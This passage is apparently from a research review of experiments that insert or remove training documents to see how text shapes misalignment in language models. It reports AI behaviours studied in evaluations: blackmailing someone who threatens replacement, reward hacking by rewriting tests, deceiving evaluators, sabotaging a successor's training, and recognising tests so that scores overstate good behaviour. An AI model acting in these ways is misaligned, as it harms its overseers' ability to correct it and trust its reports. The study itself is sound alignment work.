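OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, describes a test of the same documents on a model similar to o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The researchers made three versions of a pretrained model. They trained one on 230,000 of the aligned documents, about 340 million tokens, and another on the same number of misaligned documents. The third skipped this step. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and question answering. The researchers left out safety training, which could have strengthened or hidden the effect of the documents.

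On the questions from Tice and colleagues, the model with aligned documents behaved best of the three and the model with misaligned documents worst, as expected. The gaps were smaller than in the original experiment, especially on the unmatched questions, and all three models made far fewer misaligned choices.

The researchers then tested the models on seven chat evaluations that looked much less like the documents. One measured compliance with OpenAI's published rules for its models. Another used real ChatGPT conversations that tended to elicit deception, and a third gave the model a chance to blackmail someone who threatened to replace it. The models trained on aligned documents scored about the same as those trained on misaligned documents on five of the seven. They did better on the blackmail evaluation but worse on difficult questions about human well-being.

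Both models scored at least as well as the baseline on all seven evaluations. In particular, adding hundreds of thousands of documents about misbehaving AI did not make the model more likely to blackmail.

In the agentic evaluations, the models acted on their own in staged tasks where they could secretly break rules or cheat on coding problems that had no honest solution. The three versions did not differ significantly on average, though the model with aligned documents did best on some tests and worst on another.

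The smaller number of tokens probably doesn't fully explain the weaker results, since 340 million is not far below the 500 million that had large effects when Tice and colleagues added them late in training. OpenAI's model was also more capable, it went through reinforcement learning, and most of its evaluations were further from the content of the documents. The experiment changed all of these at once, so their effects can't be separated. OpenAI also says such documents may make a model better at recognising tests, in which case the improved chat scores would overstate the improvement in its behaviour.

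### Why the opposite documents are needed

In OpenAI's experiment, adding examples of badly behaved AI to the training documents improved the model's behaviour about as much as adding examples of well-behaved AI. The improvement therefore can't have come mainly from the choices that the AIs in the documents made. OpenAI suggests that it came from making the subject of AI alignment more salient to the model. If OpenAI had trained only the baseline and the model with aligned documents, it would have been natural to conclude that examples of well-behaved AI improve behaviour, because the second model matched or beat the first on every chat evaluation.

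The essential control is a second set of documents that covers the same subject in the same style and quantity but shows the AI doing the opposite. Comparing models trained on the two sets isolates the effect of what the AI does in the documents. Comparing a model trained on either set with one trained on neither mixes that effect with the effect of raising the subject at all.

A little algebra makes the point more exact. Let N be the rate of bad behaviour without added documents, M the rate with misaligned documents and A the rate with aligned ones. Suppose documents of either kind shift the rate by t because of what they have in common, and their opposed content moves it by c, upward in one case and downward in the other. Then

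- M = N + t + c
- A = N + t − c

and so c = (M − A)/2 and t = (M + A)/2 − N.

For the matched questions and the models that received documents throughout training, M is 51, A is 9 and N is 45, which gives c = 21 and t = −15. For the unmatched questions, c is 17 and t is −17. On this reading, the misaligned documents left the unmatched rate at 40% because their content raised it by 17 points and their subject lowered it by the same amount.

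The assumption that the two sets have equally strong content is doubtful. The aligned documents may have been more effective, in which case there might be no common effect. The difference M − A does not depend on that assumption, and it gives the combined effect of the opposed content as long as the two sets are alike in everything else.

OpenAI's design leaves one ambiguity even with both kinds of document. The baseline model skipped an entire training step, so the effect common to both kinds includes any effect that 340 million tokens of synthetic text would have regardless of subject. Separating this from the effect of the subject requires another model trained on the same amount of text about something else.

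In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a trading world in which AI dispatchers assign crews to voyages. One set of training documents describes dispatchers that follow a charter of fairness rules, and another describes dispatchers that minimise cost. They trained a control model on the same amount of unrelated text. They then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and minimising cost lead to the same choice of crew.

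In new cases where the motives conflicted, the model trained on charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time, while the model trained on cost documents chose the cheaper crew 92% of the time. Both were versions of GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion parameters, after training on 190 million tokens of documents. The fine-tuning examples fit both motives equally well, so the difference must have come from the documents. This is strong evidence that documents can determine which motive a model follows when later training does not.

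### Reward hacking and compassion for animals

A year before OpenAI's test, Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic used opposed sets of documents to study a different trait, reward hacking. Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, such as rewriting the tests that check a program instead of fixing the program. For *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, they generated one set of documents about a fictional Claude that always reward hacks when it can, and another about a Claude that never does. The documents discuss the behaviour but contain no examples of it, and both sets use the relevant keywords about equally often.

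The team continued training several pretrained models on either documents about a hacking Claude or documents about the opposite, and then gave them tasks with tempting shortcuts. In the largest model, the rate of reward hacking rose from 4.7% to 9.1% with the first set and fell to 3.5% with the second. In a version of Haiku, Anthropic's small model, it rose from 4.1% to 7.2% with the first set and fell to 2.9% with the second. However, one model in the series did not hack more after training on the first set, and another, the smallest, did not hack less after training on the second.

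Hu and colleagues also counted how often a model's notes to itself contained reasoning about how to maximise its reward. Both sets of documents raised this share in the largest model, from 0.5% without documents to 7.3% with those about a hacking Claude and 2.2% with the opposite ones. By the formulas above, t is about 4.3 points and c about 2.6, so most of the increase from the first set came from what the two sets had in common. Hu and colleagues attribute this to some documents in the second set, which claim that following the user's wishes is the best way to maximise reward. The common effect can therefore include the effect of shared claims as well as that of merely mentioning a subject.

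Further training with methods close to those used on real assistants removed the increase in attempts to overwrite tests and nearly all of the increase in deception. A slight increase in ordinary reward hacking remained, though some of the differences may be noise.

An effect that has faded may still matter. In one extra experiment, all the models showed very little reward-seeking reasoning after supervised fine-tuning. The team then trained them in an environment that rewarded hacks, and the model that had earlier been trained on documents about a hacking Claude came to reason about reward much more often than the others. A test taken straight after fine-tuning would have missed this influence.

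In a study of compassion for animals, the comparison texts differed in other ways. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, on about 3,000 synthetic documents, many of them styled as institutional reports, that present concern for animal welfare as a normal part of competent work. The model then scored 77% on 26 questions about animals, with another language model as the judge. The same model trained instead on a similar number of compassionate question-and-answer pairs scored 40%.

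The documents supplied 5.12 million relevant tokens and the answers only 0.19 million, so the gap does not show that documents work better than question-and-answer pairs in general. The gap also shrank with further training. After ordinary fine-tuning on 2,500 examples unrelated to animals, the scores were 48% and 42%. After 5,000 examples, they were 52.2% and 51.7% and no longer differed significantly.

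As an off-topic control, Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained a model on documents about urban density produced by the same procedure. It scored 44.8%, compared with 55.7% for the model trained on animal documents in that experiment, so synthetic documents in general do not explain the improvement. However, no model was trained on documents that treated animal welfare as unimportant, so the study cannot separate the effect of compassionate content from that of mentioning animals. The animal documents did increase compassion toward humans, whom they never mention, and the documents' attitude explains this more easily than their subject does.

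### Dose, wording and similarity to the test

An insertion test shows only what the added documents can do under the conditions tested, and these experiments give some idea of how much each condition matters.

The number of document tokens is a poor guide to the size of the effect. Baines and colleagues varied it from 1 million to 1 billion and found that the later fine-tuning examples mattered more. When they replaced 164 of the 8,192 neutral examples (2%) with cases in which the dispatcher picked the cheaper crew over the one the charter required, the model trained on charter documents followed the charter 13% of the time instead of 90%. A similar number of contrary examples cut the other model's preference for the cheaper crew from 92% to 46%.

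After this reversal, the first model still described and endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before. The measured effect of the documents would have been large in an evaluation based on questions about the model's values, but small in one based on its choices. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* (2026) reports a similar gap in Gemini 3 Flash. Early versions, trained on documents about Gemini's good qualities, could list those qualities but did not reliably show them in conversation.

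Wording has a surprisingly strong effect. Brazilek and Tidmarsh had three language models write documents from the same templates, then trained on each set. Compassion scores were 47% with documents by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 38% with those by Claude Haiku 4.5 and 37% with those by Grok-4-Fast, though they trained only once on each set. Worked examples also matter. Baines and colleagues found that charter documents helped models follow two rules that fine-tuning had never demonstrated, but the benefit shrank when they replaced documents showing dispatchers applying those rules with general descriptions of the same length.

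Framing can even reverse an effect. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents full of AI misbehaviour. The documents explain that the AI misbehaves only in a special mode with an invented name and behaves well otherwise. The team then fine-tuned the model on harmful advice while telling it that it was in that mode. Such fine-tuning often causes bad behaviour well beyond advice, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Outside the special mode, the model misbehaved in 17% of responses on a range of other tests, compared with 41% for a model that had the same fine-tuning and instructions but not the documents. The result did not hold reliably for a smaller and a larger model of the same family. Still, it shows that knowing a text depicts an AI misbehaving is not enough to predict the text's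 effect.

All this makes it hard to generalize from synthetic documents to ordinary training text. Tice and colleagues used roughly two million tokens of misaligned documents for each matched question, about the length of fifteen novels on a single dilemma. Each document stays on topic, describes the choice and gives the AI's reasons. Natural writing about AI covers thousands of subjects and contradicts itself, and little of it describes a situation like any particular test question.

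Tice and colleagues have some direct evidence that this matters. In other runs, they added fiction about good AI during midtraining, including 881 million tokens of public-domain novels, such as *Huckleberry Finn*, rewritten to give the characters a kind AI companion. The novels supplied more tokens than the scenario documents but lowered the rate of misaligned choices far less. Shorter stories about a virtuous being with an invented name also did much worse than the scenario documents. Tice and colleagues concede that similarity between the scenario documents and the test may be the main reason. When a reader raised the same suspicion in an online discussion of an earlier draft, they had put more weight on the density of direct description of how the being should behave, and guessed that the short stories contained perhaps a twentieth as much.

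Published results also come from documents that researchers revised until the training worked. The team at Google DeepMind got no positive result from midtraining for many weeks. It succeeded after planning each document in detail, rewriting drafts aggressively and removing stock plots, such as the character who is annoyed with Gemini and then realises it was right. This is a sensible way to develop a training method, but it means that a successful insertion test measures the effect of text selected to be unusually potent, unlike ordinary web text.

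These differences mostly suggest that experiments with synthetic documents overstate the influence of natural text, but they could also understate it. The baseline corpus already contained a lot of writing about dangerous AI, so adding more could have a small effect even if the existing writing had a large one. Hu and colleagues, who placed all their documents together at the end of pretraining, add that more capable models might pick up such influences from ordinary data even when it isn't concentrated in this way. Adding documents to a full corpus cannot show whether the influence of natural text is larger or smaller than these experiments suggest.

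### Good documents and the cause of bad behaviour

The largest effects in these experiments come from documents about AI that behaves well. These effects don't show that the models behaved badly because their corpus contained too much about AI that behaves badly. The baseline's 45% rate might come from stories about sinister machines, from what people write about protecting their own interests, or from a small model's near-random guessing on hard questions. Thousands of documents that describe the right choice in almost the same situation could lower the rate in each of these cases.

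Tice and colleagues' results fit this. When they added the aligned documents to a corpus from which they had filtered most discussion of AI, the rate on matched questions fell from 31% to 4%. The documents had a large effect even though the corpus contained little negative discussion of AI for them to counteract.

Evidence that text about bad AI raises the rate of misbehavior has to come from comparing models that received different amounts of that text. The experiments with misaligned documents provide some evidence, but it is weakest when the documents are spread across the whole corpus, which is the version most like ordinary pretraining. The same reasoning applies to the work of Kutasov and colleagues, who trained Claude on documents about its constitution and stories about admirable AIs. If the model improves, such text is useful, whatever made earlier versions misbehave.

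## Experiments that remove documents from pretraining

Removal tests use text that people wrote, so they avoid the main weakness of experiments with synthetic documents. Tice and colleagues trained one model on a corpus from which they had filtered nearly everything about AI. The results show how much misaligned choices depend on ordinary web text about AI.

### What the filter removed

The team compiled a list of 685 terms. Any one of 221 of them was enough to remove a document. These included fictional machines such as HAL 9000 and Skynet, companies such as OpenAI, organisations that work on AI safety, and general vocabulary such as "large language model". The other 464 terms worked in pairs. The filter removed a document if it contained both a word for an intelligent entity, such as "robot", and a word from one of several negative lists, such as "kills" or "dangerous", even if the two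 words were far apart and unrelated.

To tune the list, the team labelled 529 documents by hand. In 230 of them, an AI or another intelligent non-human behaved badly or came into conflict with people. The team wanted the list to catch all 230 while flagging less than 10% of the training data. The final version flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data and 7.88% of the midtraining data. The team replaced the flagged documents by sampling the remaining ones again.

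Tice and colleagues accepted many false positives so that their filter would miss little discussion of AI. The filter removed a news report about a public discussion of military ethics and a podcast transcript that mostly advertised a free course on networking but contained a remark about war with another intelligent species. Much of the flagged text was about science, software, biology or government. The experiment therefore tests the removal of nearly all discussion of AI, along with a good deal of unrelated text, so it can't isolate the effect of stories about evil machines.

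### Misaligned choices before and after post-training

Before post-training, the filtered model chose the misaligned action 31% of the time on the matched questions, compared with 45% for the unfiltered baseline, and 22% of the time on the unmatched ones, compared with 40%. The distinction between the two sets matters less here because neither model had seen the synthetic documents.

The team then gave both models the same post-training and tested them with several system prompts (instructions placed before the question). The table shows the percentage of misaligned choices.

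| Stage and prompt | Matched, unfiltered | Matched, filtered | Unmatched, unfiltered | Unmatched, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | 45 | 31 | 40 | 22 |
| After, answering instructions only | 35 | 31 | 29 | 25 |
| After, "You are an AI assistant" | 41 | 31 | 39 | 26 |
| After, "helpful, honest, and harmless" assistant | 34 | 28 | 31 | 23 |

With bare instructions, the gap shrinks to about four points on both sets, mainly because the unfiltered model improved. The filtered model hardly changed on the matched questions and got slightly worse on the unmatched ones. But in every test before post-training, the model was told that it was an AI, so the row with "You are an AI assistant" is the fairer comparison. In that row, the gap is still 10 points on matched questions and 13 on unmatched ones.

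Telling the unfiltered model that it was an AI assistant raised its rate by 6 and 10 points, but the same sentence raised the filtered model's rate by only about one point. This is consistent with the removed pages having taught the model to associate being an AI with misaligned behaviour, but it is only a clue. In Meta's Llama 2 7B, which the team tested for comparison, the rate fell from 44% with bare instructions to 30% when the model was told it was an AI assistant.

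### How many misaligned choices depended on the text

Pearl's probabilities of necessity (PN) and sufficiency (PS) express these results in terms of individual answers. Here PN is the share of the unfiltered model's misaligned answers that would have been aligned without the removed text. PS is the share of the filtered model's aligned answers that would have been misaligned if the text had been kept.

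If the text never prevented a misaligned choice (the monotonicity assumption), then for the matched questions PN is (0.45 − 0.31)/0.45, or about 0.31, and PS is (0.45 − 0.31)/(1 − 0.31), or about 0.20. PN matches the filtered model's rate only by coincidence. When the corpus includes the text, 45 of 100 answers are misaligned. Fourteen of those depend on the text, and the other 31 would be misaligned without it.

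| Questions | PN, monotonicity | PN, no such assumption | PS, monotonicity | PS, no such assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | 0.31 | 0.31 to 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 to 0.65 |
| Unmatched | 0.45 | 0.45 to 1 | 0.23 | 0.23 to 0.51 |

Without assuming monotonicity, PN can be anywhere from 0.31 to 1 on the matched questions. If PN is 1, all 45 misaligned answers depended on the text, and the text also prevented a misaligned answer in 31 other cases. Removing the text would then change 76 out of 100 answers but lower the overall rate of misaligned answers by only 14 points.

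That extreme is unlikely. Strict monotonicity is also unlikely, because the removed pages covered safety research and ethical debate as well as killer robots, and some may well have steered the model away from bad choices. The true PN is therefore probably somewhat above 0.31, but these data can't show by how much. The team has released its models and questions, so anyone could count how many answers differ in each direction, although changing the seed alone would also flip some answers.

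The formulas also don't account for variation between training runs, although each of the two rates comes from a single run. A chance result in one run would shift thousands of answers together, and asking more questions would not reveal it. The closest thing to a replication is the comparison between the two models that received the aligned synthetic documents throughout training. On matched questions, the model trained on a filtered corpus scored 4% and the one trained on an unfiltered corpus scored 9%. The filtered model again scored lower, but by five points instead of 14, because the aligned documents had already lowered the rate. When the aligned documents came only at the end of training, the filtered model did slightly worse than the unfiltered one (3% against 1%).

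The unfiltered baseline also had the strongest tendency of all the team's models to favour an answer because of its position, which pulls a score toward 50%. This probably explains only a small part of the gap. For most prompts, the models picked the first option between 40% and 60% of the time. If this tendency led a model that would otherwise score 31% to pick the first option 60% of the time, its score would rise to about 35%, still well short of 45%.

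### Why nearly a third of the choices stayed misaligned

Other text may also feed the trait. A corpus without any mention of AI would still contain office politics, fraud and coups.

The filtered model's behavior after fine-tuning fits this explanation. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their four main models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless recommendations about extreme sports. Every model developed emergent misalignment, and none was consistently more resistant than the others. After training on the medical advice, the filtered model's output included the claim that men should hold most decision-making power. So a model can become broadly misaligned even if its pretraining data contained little about AI.

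The filter may also have missed some of the text it was meant to catch. The team designed it to catch all 230 labelled examples, so its success on them is weak evidence of how well it works on other documents. Even if the 230 had been a fresh random sample, catching all of them would be consistent with a miss rate of up to about 1.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. And because the filter relies on a list of terms, it would miss a story about a treacherous machine that uses none of them.

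A developer would make different decisions depending on which explanation is right. If the filter missed relevant text, a better one would lower the rate further. Tice and colleagues suggest that future filters could use language models trained to classify documents. If text about fraud and office politics is enough to sustain the trait, no filter for text about AI will remove it. Training several models with increasingly strict filters would help tell the two explanations apart, because the rate should keep falling only if missed text was responsible.

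Some of the 31% may not reflect a disposition. A model that guessed on 62% of the questions and chose the aligned action on all the others would get the same score.

### Ignorance as an explanation for the drop

The rate may also be lower because the filtered model didn't understand the choice. Tice and colleagues note that its training data contained almost nothing about AI in high-stakes situations, so it probably lacked knowledge of the considerations involved.

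Results from a personality test suggest that this ignorance is real. Each of the test's roughly 8,000 questions has four possible answers, two of which indicate a high level of some trait. In one question, a person asks an AI whether it is all right to destroy someone's business in revenge. Before post-training, the filtered model scored higher than the unfiltered one on Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. Tice and colleagues attribute this to the filtered model's poor grasp of how an AI should behave, which moved its answers closer to chance. The gap in knowledge seems specific to AI, since after post-training the two models had nearly the same average score on seven tests of general ability (48% and 49%).

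But guessing can't explain the drop on the misalignment questions, because random answers would have moved the rates up toward 50%, and they fell to 31% and 22%. If ignorance explains the drop, it must do so less directly. In the question about designing a successor, for example, the misaligned option includes deceiving the evaluators. A model trained without documents about AI can still reject this option because ordinary writing condemns deception, while a model trained on documents about AI systems protecting their goals may be more likely to choose it.

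On this account, the removed text did raise the rate, but the filtered model's better score isn't evidence that it is loyal to its developers. The improvement might disappear once the model learned what it is and what it could gain. Post-training partly tests this, because it gave the model more than two million example conversations, many between a person and an AI assistant. The filtered model stayed at 31% on the matched questions, which is some evidence against the idea that its good behaviour depended on ignorance. This evidence is weak because the safety examples in those conversations were mostly about harmful requests from users and had little to do with deception or power-seeking by the AI.

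Researchers could learn more from a restoration test, in which they put some of the removed documents back and see whether the trait returns. If neutral explanations of how AI systems work brought the rate back to 45%, the model probably needed that knowledge to see the point of the misaligned option. If only stories and warnings about dangerous AI did so, the way those texts portray AI would be the better explanation.

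### When removal changes the effect of later training

Removing text can also change how well post-training works. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied this with toxic language in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They pretrained models with about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of cleaned web text, roughly 20 billion tokens, and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive content. The posts made up between 0% and 25% of the data, and they trained two models with different seeds for each proportion. Models trained with fewer posts got no other text in their place, so the experiment tests removal as well as insertion.

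The team gave the models 3,000 prompts, many of them hostile, about demographic groups and used an automatic tool to rate the toxicity of the continuations from 0 to 100. They then repeated the test after supervised fine-tuning and after direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a model to favour the better of two responses.

| | With 10% forum posts | Without forum posts | Removal effect |
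|---|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | 49.5 | 41.4 | 8.1 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 37.6 | 39.3 | −1.7 |
| After DPO | 27.5 | 38.9 | −11.4 |

Before post-training, the model trained on the forum posts was more toxic than the model trained without them, but after DPO it was less toxic. Someone who tested only the pretrained models would conclude that leaving the posts out would help. On a second set of prompts, the removal effect went from about 15 points before post-training to −17 after DPO.

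Li and colleagues suggest that a model trained on too few examples of toxic language does not represent it separately from other concepts, so training that suppresses toxicity also disturbs unrelated abilities. As evidence, they trained simple classifiers to recognise toxic text from the models' internal activity, and the classifiers were more accurate for a model trained with forum posts. However, after DPO, toxicity was lowest with 10% or 15% forum posts and rose again at 20%.

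The filtered model of Tice and colleagues did not show such a reversal. Its rate stayed below the unfiltered model's with every prompt. But the results with bare instructions showed a similar pattern, because post-training lowered the unfiltered model's rate on matched questions by ten points and barely lowered the filtered model's. Post-training aimed directly at deception and power-seeking might have helped the unfiltered model even more. The effect of removing documents, when measured in a pretrained model, therefore does not reliably predict the effect in the finished assistant.

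In an online discussion of an early draft, a reader raised a related worry about reward hacking. A model that has never read about reward hacking may be less likely to try it. But if the model finds a hack by chance and training rewards it, the model has less context for recognising that the hack exploits a mistake in the setup, and may learn something worse from it.

### Models that have read nothing after 1930

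Training only on text from before computers existed removes far more. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe such a model in *Introducing talkie*. It has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court decisions. Even this doesn't remove every story about artificial beings that turn on their makers. *Frankenstein* appeared in 1818, and Karel Čapek's *R.U.R.*, the play that introduced the word "robot", was available in English by 1923.

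The 1930 cutoff removes nearly everything else about the modern world. When asked to describe 2026, Talkie predicted steamships that cross between London and New York in ten days, according to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*. It would probably understand little of a question about sabotaging a successor's training.

Levine and colleagues also trained a "modern twin" on recent web pages, using the same design and amount of computation as Talkie. The twin is a useful control for general ability, but the two corpora differ in much more than their dates. Talkie's text came from scanned paper and contains many recognition errors. In a separate experiment, training on such scans was only 30% as efficient as training on human transcriptions, or 70% after simple cleaning. Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, observe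 that no available model differs from a historical one only in its cutoff date.

The removal is also incomplete. Despite a filter for anachronisms, Talkie can reproduce some details of the Second World War and the United Nations. Modern AI also influenced its post-training. The team started with examples drawn from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and similar books, but then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge Talkie's responses and fine-tuned it on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. After this process, an earlier, smaller version answered in lists, like a modern chatbot.

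There is little evidence so far about Talkie's dispositions. Levine and colleagues ask how much of what people believe about language models is a fact about the web, but they test knowledge, language, arithmetic and programming. An analysis by Jacob Polay, Chloë Farr and Jessica Jack found the model exclusionary, racist and sexist, according to *Kirekesztő, rasszista és szexista lett a levéltári anyagokon betanított mesterséges intelligencia* (2026), an article in the Hungarian history magazine Múlt-kor. Yakura and colleagues had 240 people interact with either Talkie or GPT-5.5 and predict its moral judgments. People who had talked to Talkie became less inclined to think that earlier generations were more moral, but this measures a change in the people. None of these studies tests whether Talkie deceives anyone or tries to avoid being replaced.

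Such a test would be informative mainly if the bad behaviour appeared. Suppose Talkie played a clerk in a 1920s office who learned that he was about to be dismissed and that his manager had a secret. If it blackmailed the manager, that would be good evidence that a model can acquire the tendency without reading about modern AI. If it didn't, the reason could be any of the many other things missing from its corpus, or its limited ability. Because Claude helped shape the conversational version, the test should use the base model, which the team has also released.

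## Experiments that remove or swap fine-tuning examples

Because pretraining is expensive, Tice and colleagues pretrained each version of their model only once. Fine-tuning a small model takes only hours, so researchers can remove many different sets of examples, chosen in several ways, and repeat a run when the result looks odd.

Fine-tuning data is also a promising place to look for a trait's source. Google DeepMind gave the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash only supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then compared them with the released models, which had also gone through later stages such as reinforcement learning. Their scores were very similar on tests of alignment dilemmas, unsafe answers, needless refusals and cheating on programming tasks. Most of Gemini's safety-relevant traits therefore seem to come from pretraining and SFT together. The team does not extend this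 claim to other model families.

### Removing the examples that look responsible

One possible remedy for a bad habit that a model learns from SFT is to find and delete the examples that teach it, then train again. Rosser and Lee, supervised by Josh Engels and Neel Nanda, reported a broad test of this remedy in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (July 2026). They fine-tuned the midtrained checkpoint of the open model OLMo 3 7B on about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of the data its developers had used. To save compute, they trained only a small set of added parameters (a LoRA adapter).

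They chose seven behaviours on which the fine-tuned model differed from the midtrained one:

- using bold type and similar formatting
- presenting both sides of a question
- citing ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism
- leaning politically liberal
- giving answers friendly to the Chinese government
- telling upset users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and suggesting something else

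Each behaviour had its own set of 100 questions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the answers against a written rubric.

The team scored all 25,000 fine-tuning examples in four ways to find those responsible for the behaviour. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, read each example and rated how far it might encourage the behaviour, even indirectly. A probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, measured how closely each example resembled responses that show the behaviour. A third method identified examples on which fine-tuning had shifted the model's internal activity in the same direction as on questions that elicit the behaviour. The fourth, EK-FAC, estimated each example's influence from the changes it would make to the model's parameters.

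For each behaviour and method, Rosser and Lee removed the highest-scoring 10% of examples, fine-tuned again from the same starting point and repeated the test. They then did the same with the top 25%. As a control, they removed the same number of examples at random, because a model trained on a quarter less data may show any learned habit more weakly.

Targeted removal was generally no better than random removal, whichever method chose the examples. Most strikingly, a model trained after a targeted 10% cut told people that their feelings were valid as often as before. Only about 0.2% of the examples contain "valid" together with a word such as "feelings" or "concern", so the cut was about fifty times as large as that group.

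The model cited ethical frameworks less often after the team removed the examples that the probe had picked. But it also scored like the midtrained model on all six other behaviours, so the training run had probably failed to turn it into an assistant at all. If the team had only tested how often it cited ethical frameworks, the removal would have looked successful.

The cuts may have been too small, so for the both-sides habit Rosser and Lee removed more and more examples in order of the language model's ratings. The habit weakened, but no faster than when they removed examples at random.

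They also fine-tuned one model only on coding problems and another only on reasoning and science problems. Both models still leaned liberal and presented both sides of questions. Bold type and the validation of feelings appeared more weakly, and refusal did not increase. For most of the seven behaviours, then, either kind of example is enough on its own, which makes it less surprising that removing a selected tenth of the data has little effect.

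The team deleted the double asterisks that produce bold type, so the edited examples showed answers without bold. The share of the model's answers with bold type did not fall, even though bold should be the easiest habit to remove, since a program can find every instance. This result is less certain than the others, because a reader who attempted a quick replication reported that removing bold type from more than the coding examples did reduce it.

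The study could have missed small effects. With 100 questions per behaviour, a difference of a few points is hard to tell from noise, and the small fine-tune produced a rougher assistant than the full one. At least in this setting, though, the study does rule out the large, selective drop expected if a small group of examples had taught each habit.

### A check with a known source

If removing the chosen examples doesn't remove a behaviour, the reason may only be that the scoring methods are bad at finding the examples that cause it. To check, Rosser and Lee built a dataset with a known source of the trait. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which cause emergent misalignment, with 6,000 harmless conversations. They then used each method to choose 6,000 examples to remove, retrained the model without them, and collected 100 answers to each of eight questions.

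| Examples removed | Finance examples left | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6,000 | 18.72% |
| 6,000 at random | 2,981 | 13.94% |
| Chosen by EK-FAC | 1,751 | 12.15% |
| Chosen by internal activity | 1,942 | 6.14% |
| Chosen by the probe | 1,417 | 2.65% |
| Chosen by the language model | 163 | 0.00% |
| All the finance examples | 0 | 0.00% |

Removing the finance examples, the known source of the misalignment, ended it completely. Because no bad answers remained, Pearl's probability of necessity is 1 here, even without assuming that the text never prevents a bad answer. The language model found almost all of these examples, and the probe found about three quarters. So when these two methods fail to remove a habit such as presenting both sides, a general inability to recognise relevant text is a poor explanation.

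When EK-FAC chose which examples to remove, the resulting model gave twice as many misaligned answers as when the method that used internal activity chose them, even though EK-FAC left fewer finance examples. Some finance examples may matter more than others, or the two training runs may have differed by chance. Either way, EK-FAC's failure on the seven ordinary behaviours is weak evidence about where those behaviours come from.

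The check is also limited for all four methods because the bad source was blatant, made up half the dataset and was unrelated to the other half. A method that succeeds here can find a source of that kind, but it might still miss a habit that every example supports a little.

Removing a random half of the finance examples lowered the misalignment rate by only about a quarter. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) measured this redundancy more carefully. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice and trained 12 models for each filtered dataset, with different seeds and data orders. With all the examples, about 45% of answers were misaligned. Removing a random fifth barely changed the rate. Removing the fifth with the highest estimated influence lowered it to about 40%, and removing the fifth with the lowest raised it to almost 55%.

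They also found that training on a random 5% of the data, or 295 examples, produced slightly more misalignment than training on the whole set. One could therefore divide the data at random into twenty parts, each roughly enough to produce the trait. Removing any four would leave sixteen such parts. Influence scores are still informative, because models trained on the most influential 5% gave misaligned answers up to 60% of the time, against 20% for the least influential 5%. But a developer who used them to remove a fifth of the data would conclude that the removed examples hardly mattered, when the whole dataset was the source.

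Removal can have a larger effect when harmful examples are mixed with harmless ones. *Concept Influence* (2026) tested several such mixtures. Removing the highest-scoring examples substantially reduced traits such as "evil", and training on only the top 10–20% could produce a more "evil" model than training on the full mixture.

### The exception of refusal

Refusal differed from the other six habits. Removing the examples that the probe or the language model picked reduced refusal more than removing random examples did, and training on coding problems alone did not produce it. Rosser and Lee then added the top 25% of examples for refusal to the coding problems. The resulting model refused harmful requests, and did so more than the model trained with the top 10% removed.

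This is close to a restoration test, except that they added the examples to a different dataset from the one they had removed them from. It is still unusually good evidence because they removed and inserted the same text, which Tice and colleagues did not do. The experiment still lacks a control that adds the same number of randomly chosen examples to the coding problems, since adding ordinary conversation might bring back some refusal regardless of its content.

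Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) describes a successful removal experiment at a later stage of training, also involving refusal. The model was OLMo 2 7B, which its developers trained with SFT and then with DPO, using pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The model refused harmful requests before DPO, but afterwards it often complied if the request came with an instruction about form, such as a limit of 50 words.

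The researchers used a probe to rank 378,000 preference pairs by how strongly they pushed the model toward this behaviour. Many of the top pairs preferred a response that complied with an offensive request over one that refused it. Retraining without the top 30,000 pairs, about 8% of the data, cut harmful compliance by 63%. Reversing the preference in those pairs instead cut it by 78%. Twenty language models had written the responses, and leaving out the four worst models' data cut harmful compliance by 84%.

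Here a fairly small set of examples directly taught the wrong lesson, and nothing suggests that the remaining pairs would have taught it as well. But even the most effective of these interventions left about a sixth of the behaviour in place.

### Taught and elicited behaviour

To explain why refusal depends on particular examples when presenting both sides does not, Rosser and Lee suggest that SFT teaches some behaviours and only elicits others. After midtraining, a model may already contain something like an assistant character, with a cautious tone and a liberal lean. Almost any fine-tuning that gets the model to answer as an assistant would then bring out the whole character, including habits that the examples never show.

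OLMo 3 had plenty of opportunity to learn such a character during midtraining, which included 100 billion tokens of mathematics, code, worked reasoning and instruction following. Some of that text came from an older fine-tuning collection that the developers also used for SFT. Removing an example from the SFT data may therefore leave similar examples in the model's earlier training data.

Rosser and Lee tested the idea by getting the midtrained model to act more like an assistant without further training. Without this help, it gave usable answers as an assistant only 14.5% of the time, compared with 49% for their small fine-tune and 98% for the published model. A low score for presenting both sides, for example, might therefore mean only that the model had gone off topic. Rosser and Lee started the model's reasoning with "Okay," a common opening for such reasoning, and separately restricted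 the comparison to usable answers.

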